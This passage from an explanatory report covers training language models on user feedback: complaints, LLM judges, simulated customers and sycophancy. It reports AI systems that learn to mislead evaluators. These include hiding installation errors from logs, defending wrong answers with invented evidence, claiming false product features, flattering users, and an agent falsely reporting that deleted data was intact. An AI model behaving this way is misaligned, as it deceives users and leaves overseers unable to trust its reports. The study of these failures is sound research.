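Training on complaints helped on MT-Bench but hurt on WildBench, where Vicuna did worse than before any training. The LMSYS results were similar, except that Mistral gained nothing on MT-Bench either. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may stop following instructions closely. That's plausible, because someone who complains that an answer was too short wanted a longer one, but the next person with a similar request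 may have meant exactly what they wrote.

Another possible reason is that the model that read the complaint also read the old answer and may have copied some of its weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the complaint. Many of the messages treated as complaints may also not have been complaints. When Liu and colleagues tested their automatic detector on conversations they had labelled by hand, only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback.

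The old answers also came from weaker models. If GPT-4o-mini would never have made a mistake, a message pointing it out gives it no new information. The study gives good reason not to patch a weak model's answers when a much better model is available to write new ones, but a developer whose own model is already among the best does not have that option.

### Revising with and without the complaint

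Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback helps but that the usual scoring hides the benefit. In their experiments, the revising model always saw the old answer, and the researchers varied only whether it also saw the user's remark. This tests the remark's effect more cleanly than comparing a revision with an answer written from scratch.

The experiment began with 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model that were assumed to be right. Gemini 3 Flash then added errors to the answers by reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping one name or number for another, or inverting a piece of logic. In the paper's example of an omission, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Gemini also wrote three short remarks that a user might type.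 One explained how to fix the error, another identified the problem without giving the solution, and the vaguest said only that the answer was wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash itself and the much smaller Qwen3-8B each tried to repair the answers. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

| Revising model | No remark | Told only that it is wrong | Told what is wrong | Told how to fix it |
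|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for the small model. Its text reports 42.7% without a remark and 77.9% with the full remark, while its table reports 49.2% and 80.8%. The table is probably correct, because its figures match the averages of the separate results for the four kinds of error. The gain is more than 30 points in both sets.

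The same remarks improved the large model's results by about 9 points and the small one's by 32. The idea of usable information predicts this difference, since a remark adds less for a model that could have found the error by itself. Even "wrong" helped somewhat, presumably because it showed the model that there was an error to find. But in a breakdown by kind of error, it reduced the large model's success with reversed causes from 84.8% to 79.6%. The researchers tried the vaguer remarks on only 400 cases each, against 2,000 for the full explanation, so small differences here mean little.

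They then repeated the comparison with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The small model rose from 26% to 53%, and the large model, as described earlier, from 70% to 89%.

### What "resolved" means

The experiment with planted errors could not show whether users have private evidence, because it supplied that evidence itself. Gemini made each error and wrote the remark using information about exactly what the error was. The judge marked each revision against the same explanation that the revising model had read. The result shows that models can use a correct hint, but real users may have noticed nothing or may be mistaken.

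Real users also give fully usable feedback much less often than simulated users do. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* compares a set of simulated users with real ones from WildChat. It counts a remark as fully usable if it is relevant, identifies a problem, is specific and can be acted on. Based on a language model's labels, the simulated users gave such feedback on 97.0% of tasks and the real ones on 50.4%. The gap hardly changed when the researchers matched the kinds of task. Tests with simulated users are therefore likely to overstate how well any method of learning from feedback works.

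The experiment with real complaints avoids that problem but has another. Nobody had planted an error, so a complaint counted as "resolved" if the revision did what the user asked. Only one version of the model had read the request, so that version should resolve more complaints even if the user was wrong.

The judge's verdicts were also unreliable on the real complaints. In a sample of 63 cases, their agreement with human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The true increase could therefore be considerably larger or smaller than the measured rise from 70% to 89%.

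Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% of complaints that seemed to apply to everyone. This was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded remarks like the one about vegan pasta, which express a user's own aims and so contain the private evidence most likely to last. The study may therefore understate how much feedback helps the person who gave it, and it shows little about how much the excluded complaints would help or harm a general model.

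*Different Feedback, Different Updates* divides feedback more strictly. It breaks each message into parts and sorts them by whether every correct answer to the original request would need the change. Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the parts of real messages as required changes, 42.9% as optional refinements, and 37.7% as giving no reliable direction for improvement. These are one small model's judgements, but they suggest that only a minority of what users write is a correction that applies to everyone.

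In the real-data experiment, the large model satisfied 70% of the complaints without reading them. If that figure is even roughly right, most of these users were asking for something a good model could have worked out from the conversation. Users' private evidence could matter in the remaining 30% of cases, and the complaint resolved about two-thirds of those.

### Why an LLM judge can miss the fix

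Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. On the real conversations, it usually preferred the revision written without feedback. Even when only the revision written with feedback had resolved the issue, Gemini chose it in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. On the planted errors, it did so in 55% and 81% of such cases.

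The researchers' explanation is that a model has trouble recognising a repair it could not have made. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had removed the planted error. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error without the remark, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the remark to fix it. A model used as a judge therefore tends to be least accurate in the cases where users' feedback helps most.

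That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge almost always spotted a planted error when nothing else had changed. It preferred o3's original answer to the damaged copy in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the kind of error. Even if all its failures were among the cases that the large model could fix only with help, it would still have judged more than three-quarters of those correctly. With the revised answers, it judged only 55% correctly. The revisions also differed in wording and layout, and those differences seem to have affected the judge's choices more than the error did.

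A further experiment supports this. The researchers took revisions that had failed to fix the planted error and had the model revise them again, either with the remark or without it. In 123 cases, only the revision made with the remark removed the error. The judge preferred that revision in 34% of these cases, although both versions had been revised twice. The paper's title calls feedback a signal that language models "can not detect", but it would be more accurate to say that the judge could detect many of the planted errors and gave them too little weight.

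The judge's mistakes are easier to explain on the real conversations. Without the information that a user wanted a table, it might reasonably prefer a well-written essay. Liu and colleagues' reward model also lacked information about what users wanted, which is why its preference for answers written with feedback rose from 19% to 48% on LMSYS once its input included the complaint.

Showing the judge what the user said helps, but may not be enough. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave LLM judges a reference answer and told them to grade against it. The judges often failed to do so when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. The study deliberately swapped in answers that did not fit the questions, so some of these failures are understandable. But a judge with information only about public holidays may just as readily reject a user's correct statement that an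 office closes on its founder's birthday.

Developers who use an LLM judge to select training data may therefore discard the repairs that depended most on users and keep those the model could have made by itself. The training results would then make user feedback look useless.

### Star ratings and search words

Similar problems appeared before chatbots were common. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues tried to improve a system at eBay that translated product titles from English into Spanish. They had star ratings for 69,412 translated titles, half of which had the full five stars.

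Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the same translations, and their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). The annotators hardly agreed with one another either, so this does not prove that the users were wrong. The users were shoppers, and they could have been rating the picture, the product or their last delivery instead of the translation.

The training results were clearer. The researchers measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. The original system scored 28.38, and 28.19 after training directly on the star ratings. When the researchers assigned the ratings to translations at random and trained again, the score was still 28.19, so the real ratings were no more useful to this method than random ones.

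The star ratings made no measurable difference when the system was given translations to imitate. Using only the five-star translations gave a much better score, 34.35, but a random selection of the same size scored 34.16, and using every translation scored 34.47. The improvement came from seeing product titles, which the system's original training data lacked. Without the random selection, the researchers could easily have credited the improvement to the users' ratings.

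They had more success with a signal shoppers gave while trying to buy something. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers recorded the search and rewarded the system for using the shopper's words. One person looking for a bicycle lock had searched for "candado", while the translated title used "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. The search gave the system evidence it didn't already have about what this shopper called the product.

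Training on these search words raised the share of them that appeared in the translations from 46% to 68%, compared with 63% for the best system that did not use them as a reward. This gain is partly to be expected, since the system was trained for exactly this result. Its BLEU score reached 34.52, hardly above the 34.39 that came from imitating all the clicked translations. The system therefore learned something about shoppers' vocabulary from the search words, but it did not become a much better translator in general.

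### A check that developers can run

Training methods that use follow-up messages, such as the one in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, depend on those messages containing something the model can use. A developer can test this before training anything:

1. Collect logged answers that drew a complaint and for which a true outcome is available, for instance from hidden tests or from a specification that someone wrote before seeing the answer.
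2. Have the strongest available model revise each answer with the user's complaint, giving it plenty of time to reason.
3. Have the same model revise the same answer without the complaint, with the same instructions and the same amount of time.
4. Add a control in which the complaint says only that something is wrong, and another that uses a complaint about a different answer.
5. Score every revision against the true outcome, without letting the scorer know which version it is.

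The score must not come from users' approval, because people may thank an agent for failed work, as Kongsilp's simulated customers did. It should not come from an LLM judge's general preference either, for the reasons above.

Suppose a developer does this with 200 faulty versions of the working-days function and tests the revisions against each office's real calendar. Of the revisions, 150 pass with the complaint and 120 without it. For 110 versions, the revision passes both ways; for 40, only with the complaint; and for 10, only without it. If complaints made no difference, the 50 cases where the results differ should split about evenly, with a typical gap of around seven, the square root of 50. A gap of 30 is strong evidence that the complaints helped.

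The controls show why the complaints helped. If 148 revisions also pass when the complaint is only "this is wrong", the complaints helped mainly by prompting the model to check its work, and the users' specific knowledge added almost nothing. If only 122 pass, the content of the complaints made the difference, and the developer can read the 40 cases to see what the users knew. If most of these complaints named a local holiday, a general model should learn to ask which holidays the office observes, because training it to include a holiday such as the founder's birthday would break the function for everyone else.

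A reaction can pass the earlier comparison of two predictors and still fail this check. For example, a bare "wrong" may predict very well that an answer has failed but give the model little help in fixing it. The check also doesn't work for thanks, which leave nothing to revise, so praise still has to be tested by comparing predictors.

Complaints can lose their value as models improve, so developers who reuse old feedback should repeat the check with each new model. They should run it separately for complaints about facts, failed tests and misunderstood aims.

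## When users cannot check the result

A user who runs the working-days function learns something about whether it works, but a customer who asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a flight usually sees only the agent's reply. If the agent writes that it has cancelled the flight, the customer may thank it sincerely, and a developer may interpret the thanks correctly, even though the booking is still in the airline's database. As shown earlier, a reaction can't convey information the user didn't have. Kongsilp's simulations tested what happens when a model trains on such reactions day after day.

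### Learning overnight from the day's work

Kongsilp used two very small versions of the open model Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each simulated day, the model attempted 30 tasks, and a judge chose which of them the model would train on that night. Regular exams on tasks kept out of training measured its progress. Most of the 127 runs lasted two weeks, and some lasted as long as a year.

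Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model reads a request, searches and buys something. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the purchase fits the request. In the first experiment, the simulated user reacted plainly, said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase, and stayed silent a fifth of the time. The 0.6-billion-parameter model started with a score of about 13.

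| What chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 | Course of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | Reached 62 within a week and stayed there |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 | Rose slowly, and two of five runs hardly improved |
| The model's judgement of its own attempt | 27 | Rose to 55 by day 7, then fell |
| The same, with the user's words added | 23 | Rose to 45 by day 7, then fell |
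| Nothing (no training) | 14 | Stayed near the start |

The decline did not reverse in five year-long runs in which the model judged itself with the user's words added. These runs peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14 and ended at 5. A single run that learned from the true outcome was at 61 on the last day. Three other ways of arranging the trainable weights, meant to protect earlier learning, didn't prevent the decline.

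Between 17% and 47% of what the self-judging runs learned came from failed attempts. These bad lessons are the obvious explanation for the weaker results, but the self-judging runs with more of them did only slightly worse than those with fewer. The self-judging runs also trained on second attempts at failed tasks, which the true-outcome runs never got, so the judge wasn't the only difference between the two groups.

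The skill was just to finish a task by buying something. Before training, the model did this in only 19% of exam tasks and ran out of steps in the rest. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases fitted the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the model had mostly stopped buying. A few examples can probably teach or destroy a habit this simple, but a subtler skill might respond differently.

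### Polite reactions to failure

Kongsilp then used a separate small model to do the judging by reading users' reactions. Nightly training didn't change this small model, so the shopping model couldn't influence how it was judged. The first version learned slowly from the plain-spoken user and reached an average of 40 by day 14.

In the second version, the simulated users behaved more like people, and some gave up politely. One shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The reader gave this reply its top score with 92% confidence. Three of the five runs trained on one to three such messages on the first night. They scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57.

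The stricter third version accepted only clear verdicts and misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, instead of 15.8%. The comparison makes the new reader look somewhat better than it is, because its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers message. A larger reader might not have solved the problem. The model that labelled the training data was about fifty times larger, and it misclassified half of the politely unhappy messages as approval, even though it had written them.

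With the stricter reader, four of five runs were between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had fallen to 0 after learning from a single give-up. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. Few users gave a clear verdict, so these runs learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more in the true-outcome runs. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but runs with the first reader had held their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp suggests limiting a true-outcome run to two lessons a day, which would help settle the question.

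Across 97 of the two-week runs, the share of lessons that were failed attempts correlated at −0.81 with the final score. That correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failed attempts to learn from. The first night gives a fairer comparison, since every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3, and none of the other thirteen did.

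### Customers who could not see the database

The WebShop shoppers at least knew what the model had bought. For the final experiment, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, which extends an earlier test called τ-bench and has an agent serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. In τ-bench, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds only if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent's messages include all the information the task requires.

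One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent failed, but the customer wrote, in a mix of French and English, that everything was perfect. The stricter reader gave the message the highest score with 99% confidence, and the conversation was used as a lesson.

Of the conversations that the reader accepted, 80% were failures. The larger model initially completed 25% of the airline exam tasks and 11% of the shop tasks, so conversations picked at random would at first have been about as good to train on. In a test before training, the reader found approval after 50% of the completed shop tasks and only 6% of the failed ones, so those customers had evidently noticed a difference. In the airline tasks, however, it found approval more often after failed tasks than after completed ones.

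The table shows the share of exam tasks completed on the first day and after 30 days. The models never practised the phone tasks.

| Model and source of lessons | All tasks | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, true outcome | 23% → 13% | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| 1.7 billion, reactions | 23% → 4% | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| 0.6 billion, true outcome | 21% → 13% | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |
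| 0.6 billion, reactions | 21% → 15% | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |

The reactions weren't responsible for all of the fall from 23% to 4%, because the runs that learned from true outcomes also got worse, ending at 13%. About three-quarters of their lessons came from the airline, where the models succeeded most often, and this may have narrowed their skills. With three runs in each condition, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The airline results are much clearer. All three of the larger model's true-outcome runs ended at 35%, while the runs that learned from reactions ended at 6%, 0% and 0%.

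These customers were also language models, and real customers may be less polite. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users are consistently more polite than real users. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared real and simulated customers using 2,790 real conversations with an AI agent selling a Chinese matchmaking service. A language model wrote the customer's next message at several points in a conversation, and a second model classified the real and simulated messages. Among people who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulated customer that it could lose interest didn't fix the mismatch. Real customers may therefore thank an agent for failed work less often than Kongsilp's simulated customers did. But a blunt customer who can't see the database still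 can't report that the cancellation is missing.

### What training learns from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general argument about evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did and have to guess the rest. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that the log shows no sign of a failed installation.

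Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure is worth −6 because it's harder to repair, and leaving the software alone is worth 0. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks with probability p that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise that it left the software alone. The empty log's expected value is then −6p, which is better than −5 whenever p is below 5/6. Even an evaluator who is 80% sure that the assistant hid a failure would prefer the empty log to an honest error message, and so reward the assistant for hiding errors.

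For any course of events, let G be its true value and G_obs the value that the evaluator expects after seeing the visible part. With enough comparisons, ordinary training from human feedback favours whatever behaviour has the highest average G_obs. Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistakes into an overestimate, E⁺, which is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise, and an underestimate, E⁻, which is G − G_obs when that is positive and zero otherwise. It follows that

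G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻.

If the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best, it has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the behaviour that is, so its average G_obs − G is higher. By the equation, it must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call a larger overestimate that makes behaviour look better *deceptive inflation*, whether or not there is any intention to deceive.

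The theorem concerns cases where reducing the underestimate makes the result worse for the user, which the paper calls *overjustification*. In the paper's example, a successful installation normally leaves the log empty, and a suspicious evaluator takes this to mean that nothing happened. Training then teaches the assistant to print a long report that the user would rather not have.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator's beliefs don't adapt to the assistant's behavior. If the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaved, the errors would cancel out on average, but no real user meets both conditions.

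A developer could instead try to correct for what the user believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses an old case in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and people watching a video approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. If the developer knows what they believed, their approval is good evidence that they want the ball grasped. In the same way, the airline customer's thanks show that they wanted their flights cancelled, but the developer still needs another source to know whether the agent cancelled them.

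Even a developer who knows exactly what the user believes may not be able to work out the user's preferences from feedback. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages, comparing logs cannot show how much the user minds the difference. Lang and colleagues tested a correction for the user's beliefs in four toy cases. Ordinary training led to the wrong behaviour in all four, while the corrected version did so in one, where the feedback left this kind of ambiguity.

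### Training that raised approval of wrong answers

The best-known experiment on real people is now mainly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge small models' answers before and after training. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge it. In the other, the model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to check it and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had the correct answers to both.

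| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the share of correct answers barely changed, but the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Some of the faulty programs were harder to read and passed every test the students wrote, usually three to five. Running the code gave the students private evidence, but only about the cases they thought to test.

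In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the original code and found serious problems with the question task. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. During training, the answering model was given a passage cut so short that in 86% to 88% of cases it didn't contain enough to settle the question. Chandna and colleagues restored the missing text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training on the Chatbot Arena reward then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

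That doesn't refute the human results, since the replication covered only one of the three settings and recruited no new evaluators. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short. Restoring the truncation while keeping the newer model left accuracy close to chance, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original effect may therefore have depended on the older model or other details.

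The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real evaluators can't check everything either. Their experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training from human feedback has this effect, but it is reasonable evidence about training with a judge that can't check the answer, as when a developer learns from customers who can't see the database.

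### Ratings after the outcome is known

If users give feedback before they know the outcome, a developer can ask them afterwards. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, while the shopper had to ask. The researchers scored a decision as −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper needed, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and otherwise as the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

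In one experiment, a chatbot was trained on ratings that a simulated shopper gave straight after the conversation. Its ratings rose throughout training while its true scores fell below zero. It learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar effect in a marketplace test. Training on ratings led to more top marks, but also to more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading.

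The researchers trained a second chatbot on ratings that the simulated shopper gave after learning whether the purchase met its needs. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person rated the chatbot before and after learning how the purchase had turned out.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
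| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Judged by their immediate ratings, the two chatbots looked equally good. Immediate ratings of the second chatbot correlated with how well people had chosen, but ratings of the first did not. The usefulness of a rating therefore depends partly on how the model has learned to affect the people who give it.

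In training, the outcomes were simulated, and Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulator makes mistakes. The simulator doesn't take the chatbot's sales talk as input, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. That removes an incentive to mislead, but it doesn't create new evidence about the world. In the experiment, the simulator could use a table of true features to predict what the shopper would discover. Without access to the airline's database, a simulator could not reliably determine whether the flight was cancelled. The study also covers a simple choice with a single consequence, and its participants weren't spending their own money.

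### Which answers users can check

A user's immediate reaction is more useful when the user can check the answer quickly and easily. The table sorts some common requests roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Request | When the user can check | What checking takes |
|---|---|---|
| A birthday poem, or a friendlier tone | At once | Reading it |
| Code that should run without crashing | Within minutes | Running it |
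| A summary of a long report | At once | Reading the report, which the user wanted to avoid |
| A translation into a language the user can't read | At once, with help | Another speaker or another tool |
| Cancelling a flight | At once, if the booking is visible | Looking it up |
| Code that must handle every public holiday | Partly at once, fully over a year | Careful tests, or waiting |
| Advice on which television to buy | After delivery | Buying it |
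| A letter to a landlord | After weeks | Waiting for the reply |
| Tax advice | After months or years, if ever | An accountant, or an audit |
| Advice to wait and see about a symptom | Perhaps never | A doctor, and even then some doubt |

Economists call services like those in the last two rows *credence goods*, meaning that buyers can't judge their quality well even after using them. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies the idea to AI systems that give medical, legal and financial advice. A patient who recovers after following such advice may have recovered without it, and waiting longer won't make that patient's thanks much more informative. For these requests, the developer needs experts to judge the advice.

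Even when users can check an answer, it may not be worth their time. Suppose a wrong answer would cost the user $200 and one answer in twenty is wrong. Checking then saves at most $10 on average, so someone who values their time at $30 an hour should spend no more than 20 minutes on it. If the model improves until one answer in a hundred is wrong, the limit falls to four minutes. Users of better models therefore have reason to check less, and approval becomes weaker evidence when fewer people check, as in the earlier worked example.

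Checking a result early can also mislead users. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), agents ran simulated small businesses for 90 days. Training on daily scores for restocking individual items raised those scores but lowered profit over the full period, because each day's orders affected later days through delivery fees, ageing stock and shared cash. An owner who reviewed the orders each morning might have been pleased with every one while the business lost money.

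### Showing the outcome, asking later and using records

The easiest remedy is to show users the outcome before they react. After a cancellation, the interface could show the customer's bookings next to the agent's message. The bookings should come straight from the database, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong even when nothing has trained it to mislead. *RECEIPT* (2026) describes a script that deleted a database but returned a success code, after which the agent reported that the data was still there. For the working-days function, the interface could run the code and show a calendar with the counted days marked, so the user could spot the founder's birthday without writing a test.

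Software can catch some failures without the user by comparing the database with the request. But only the user knows whether the agent cancelled the flight they meant, so it makes sense to use both the software check and the user's feedback.

When the outcome comes later, the developer can wait to ask about it. It could ask a payroll clerk about the function after the next pay day, and a tenant about the letter after a month. Fewer people will reply than would have clicked a button at the time, and the outcome may have causes other than the model's answer. For example, a landlord might give way because the flat is hard to let. The developer should therefore ask what happened, such as whether the landlord disputed the notice period, as well as whether the user is satisfied.

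Developers can record what users do afterwards without asking them for a reply. Kongsilp proposes learning from returned items, cancellations, edits and repeated requests, arguing that people don't do these things out of politeness, but hasn't yet tested the idea. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI agent, already tracks whether the agent's edits stay in the user's code, though an edit can also stay because nobody looked at it. The company reports that training on live use made edits 2.28% more likely to stay and dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less likely. It also warns that a model trained this way can learn to exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores the data.

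Reopened support tickets have the same weakness. Suppose customers thank an agent in 1,000 conversations, and 800 of these are failures, as in the τ²-bench experiment. Within a month, 60% of the customers with failed requests notice and reopen their tickets, along with 2% of the others. Of the 484 reopened tickets, 480 are failures, so reopening is very strong evidence that something went wrong. But only 196 (38%) of the 516 tickets that stay closed are successes, so a developer who trained on the closed tickets would still be training mostly on failures.

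If 95% of the customers with failed requests noticed the failure, 236 tickets would stay closed, and 83% of those would be successes. A month without further contact is good evidence of success only where nearly everyone affected by a failure would notice it and come back, as customers might if they were charged again for a cancelled flight. Until that charge is due, the developer has no reason to count the conversation as a success.

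## When approval rewards flattery

A user who can check an answer may still rate it for other reasons. Suppose someone writes a function that counts working days and asks a chatbot to review it. One answer praises the tidy code, while another points out that the function counts the last day twice. The user could test that claim within a minute but might still prefer the praise.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user even when it is inaccurate or against the user's interests. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy, because the user is often right. But a thumbs-up looks the same whether or not the user was right, so a developer who trains on ratings may teach a model to agree with everybody.

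### Two sources of approval

A simple formula shows how this happens:

approval = a·quality + b·agreement + noise.

The terms a and b are how much users care about each factor, and noise covers moods and stray clicks. In the simplest kind of training on approval, the model writes several answers to a request, and the developer trains it on the one with the highest rating. This favours whatever makes ratings differ. If agreement varies a lot between answers, it will have a large effect even if users care about it less than quality.

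Suppose users care twice as much about quality as about agreement, so a = 2 and b = 1. Among the model's answers, quality has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1. Agreement is easier to change because a model can always add praise or drop an objection, so its standard deviation is 2. Noise has a standard deviation of 1, and all three are independent and follow bell curves. The variance of approval is then 2²·1² + 1²·2² + 1² = 9, of which quality and agreement contribute 4 each.

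The best-rated of ten answers will be rated about 4.6 points above average. Quality accounts for 2.05 of those points, agreement for another 2.05, and luck for the rest. If training continues until the model nearly always gives the best answer it can, quality will vary half as much as before, but agreement will vary just as much.

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of quality | 1 | 0.5 |
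| Standard deviation of agreement | 2 | 2 |
| Quality gained by picking the best of ten | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Agreement gained by picking the best of ten | 2.05 | 2.51 |
| Share of the gain in approval due to agreement | 44% | 67% |
| Share of the variance in quality that ratings explain | 44% | 17% |

The users are the same in both columns and still care twice as much about quality. Their ratings give less information about it because the answers no longer differ much in quality.

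When the user is wrong, agreeing with them makes the answer worse. With these weights, losing a unit of quality lowers approval by two points, so flattery still raises approval whenever it adds more than two units of agreement for each unit of quality lost.

Anyone who reads the prompt and the answer can see how far the answer agrees with the user. The part of the user's approval that comes from this agreement therefore adds no new information, and a developer who could estimate its size could subtract it.

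### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training on a reward model increases agreement with false beliefs. Developers usually train for a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

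Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. If agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections, training with β = 1 raises the share to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. If corrections score higher, the same training makes agreement rarer. If the original model never agrees, the share stays at zero.

Average rewards can be a poor guide to the effects of strong optimisation. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a false claim and the other half correct it. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score below every correction, but the tenth is charming enough to score above them all. If a developer picks the higher-scoring of two answers, the chosen answer agrees with the claim only 30% of the time, which looks like an improvement. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 32, the figure rises to 81%, because a set that large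 usually contains at least one of the charming answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the best-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

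These reward models therefore favoured truthful answers on most prompts, yet across all the prompts, a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning gave sycophantic answers more often than the version without it. The averages may have been a poor guide to the effect of training because the researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct, and its ordinary answers might score differently.

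They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. An independent rater may know the user is mistaken, but a user who holds the false belief will think the correction is wrong. They haven't tested this. If they are right, deployment ratings are more biased in this way than paid annotators' ratings, because deployment ratings nearly always come from the person who asked.

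### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known release of a sycophantic model began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also included memory changes and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

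Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

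The A/B test could not have settled the testers' doubts because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which can rise when a model becomes more agreeable. In terms of the formula, the reward and the measurements the company used to check it both contained b·agreement.

The rollout finished on April 25, and by Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give its testers' impressions more weight, to try some models first with users who volunteer, and to publish the known limitations of each update.

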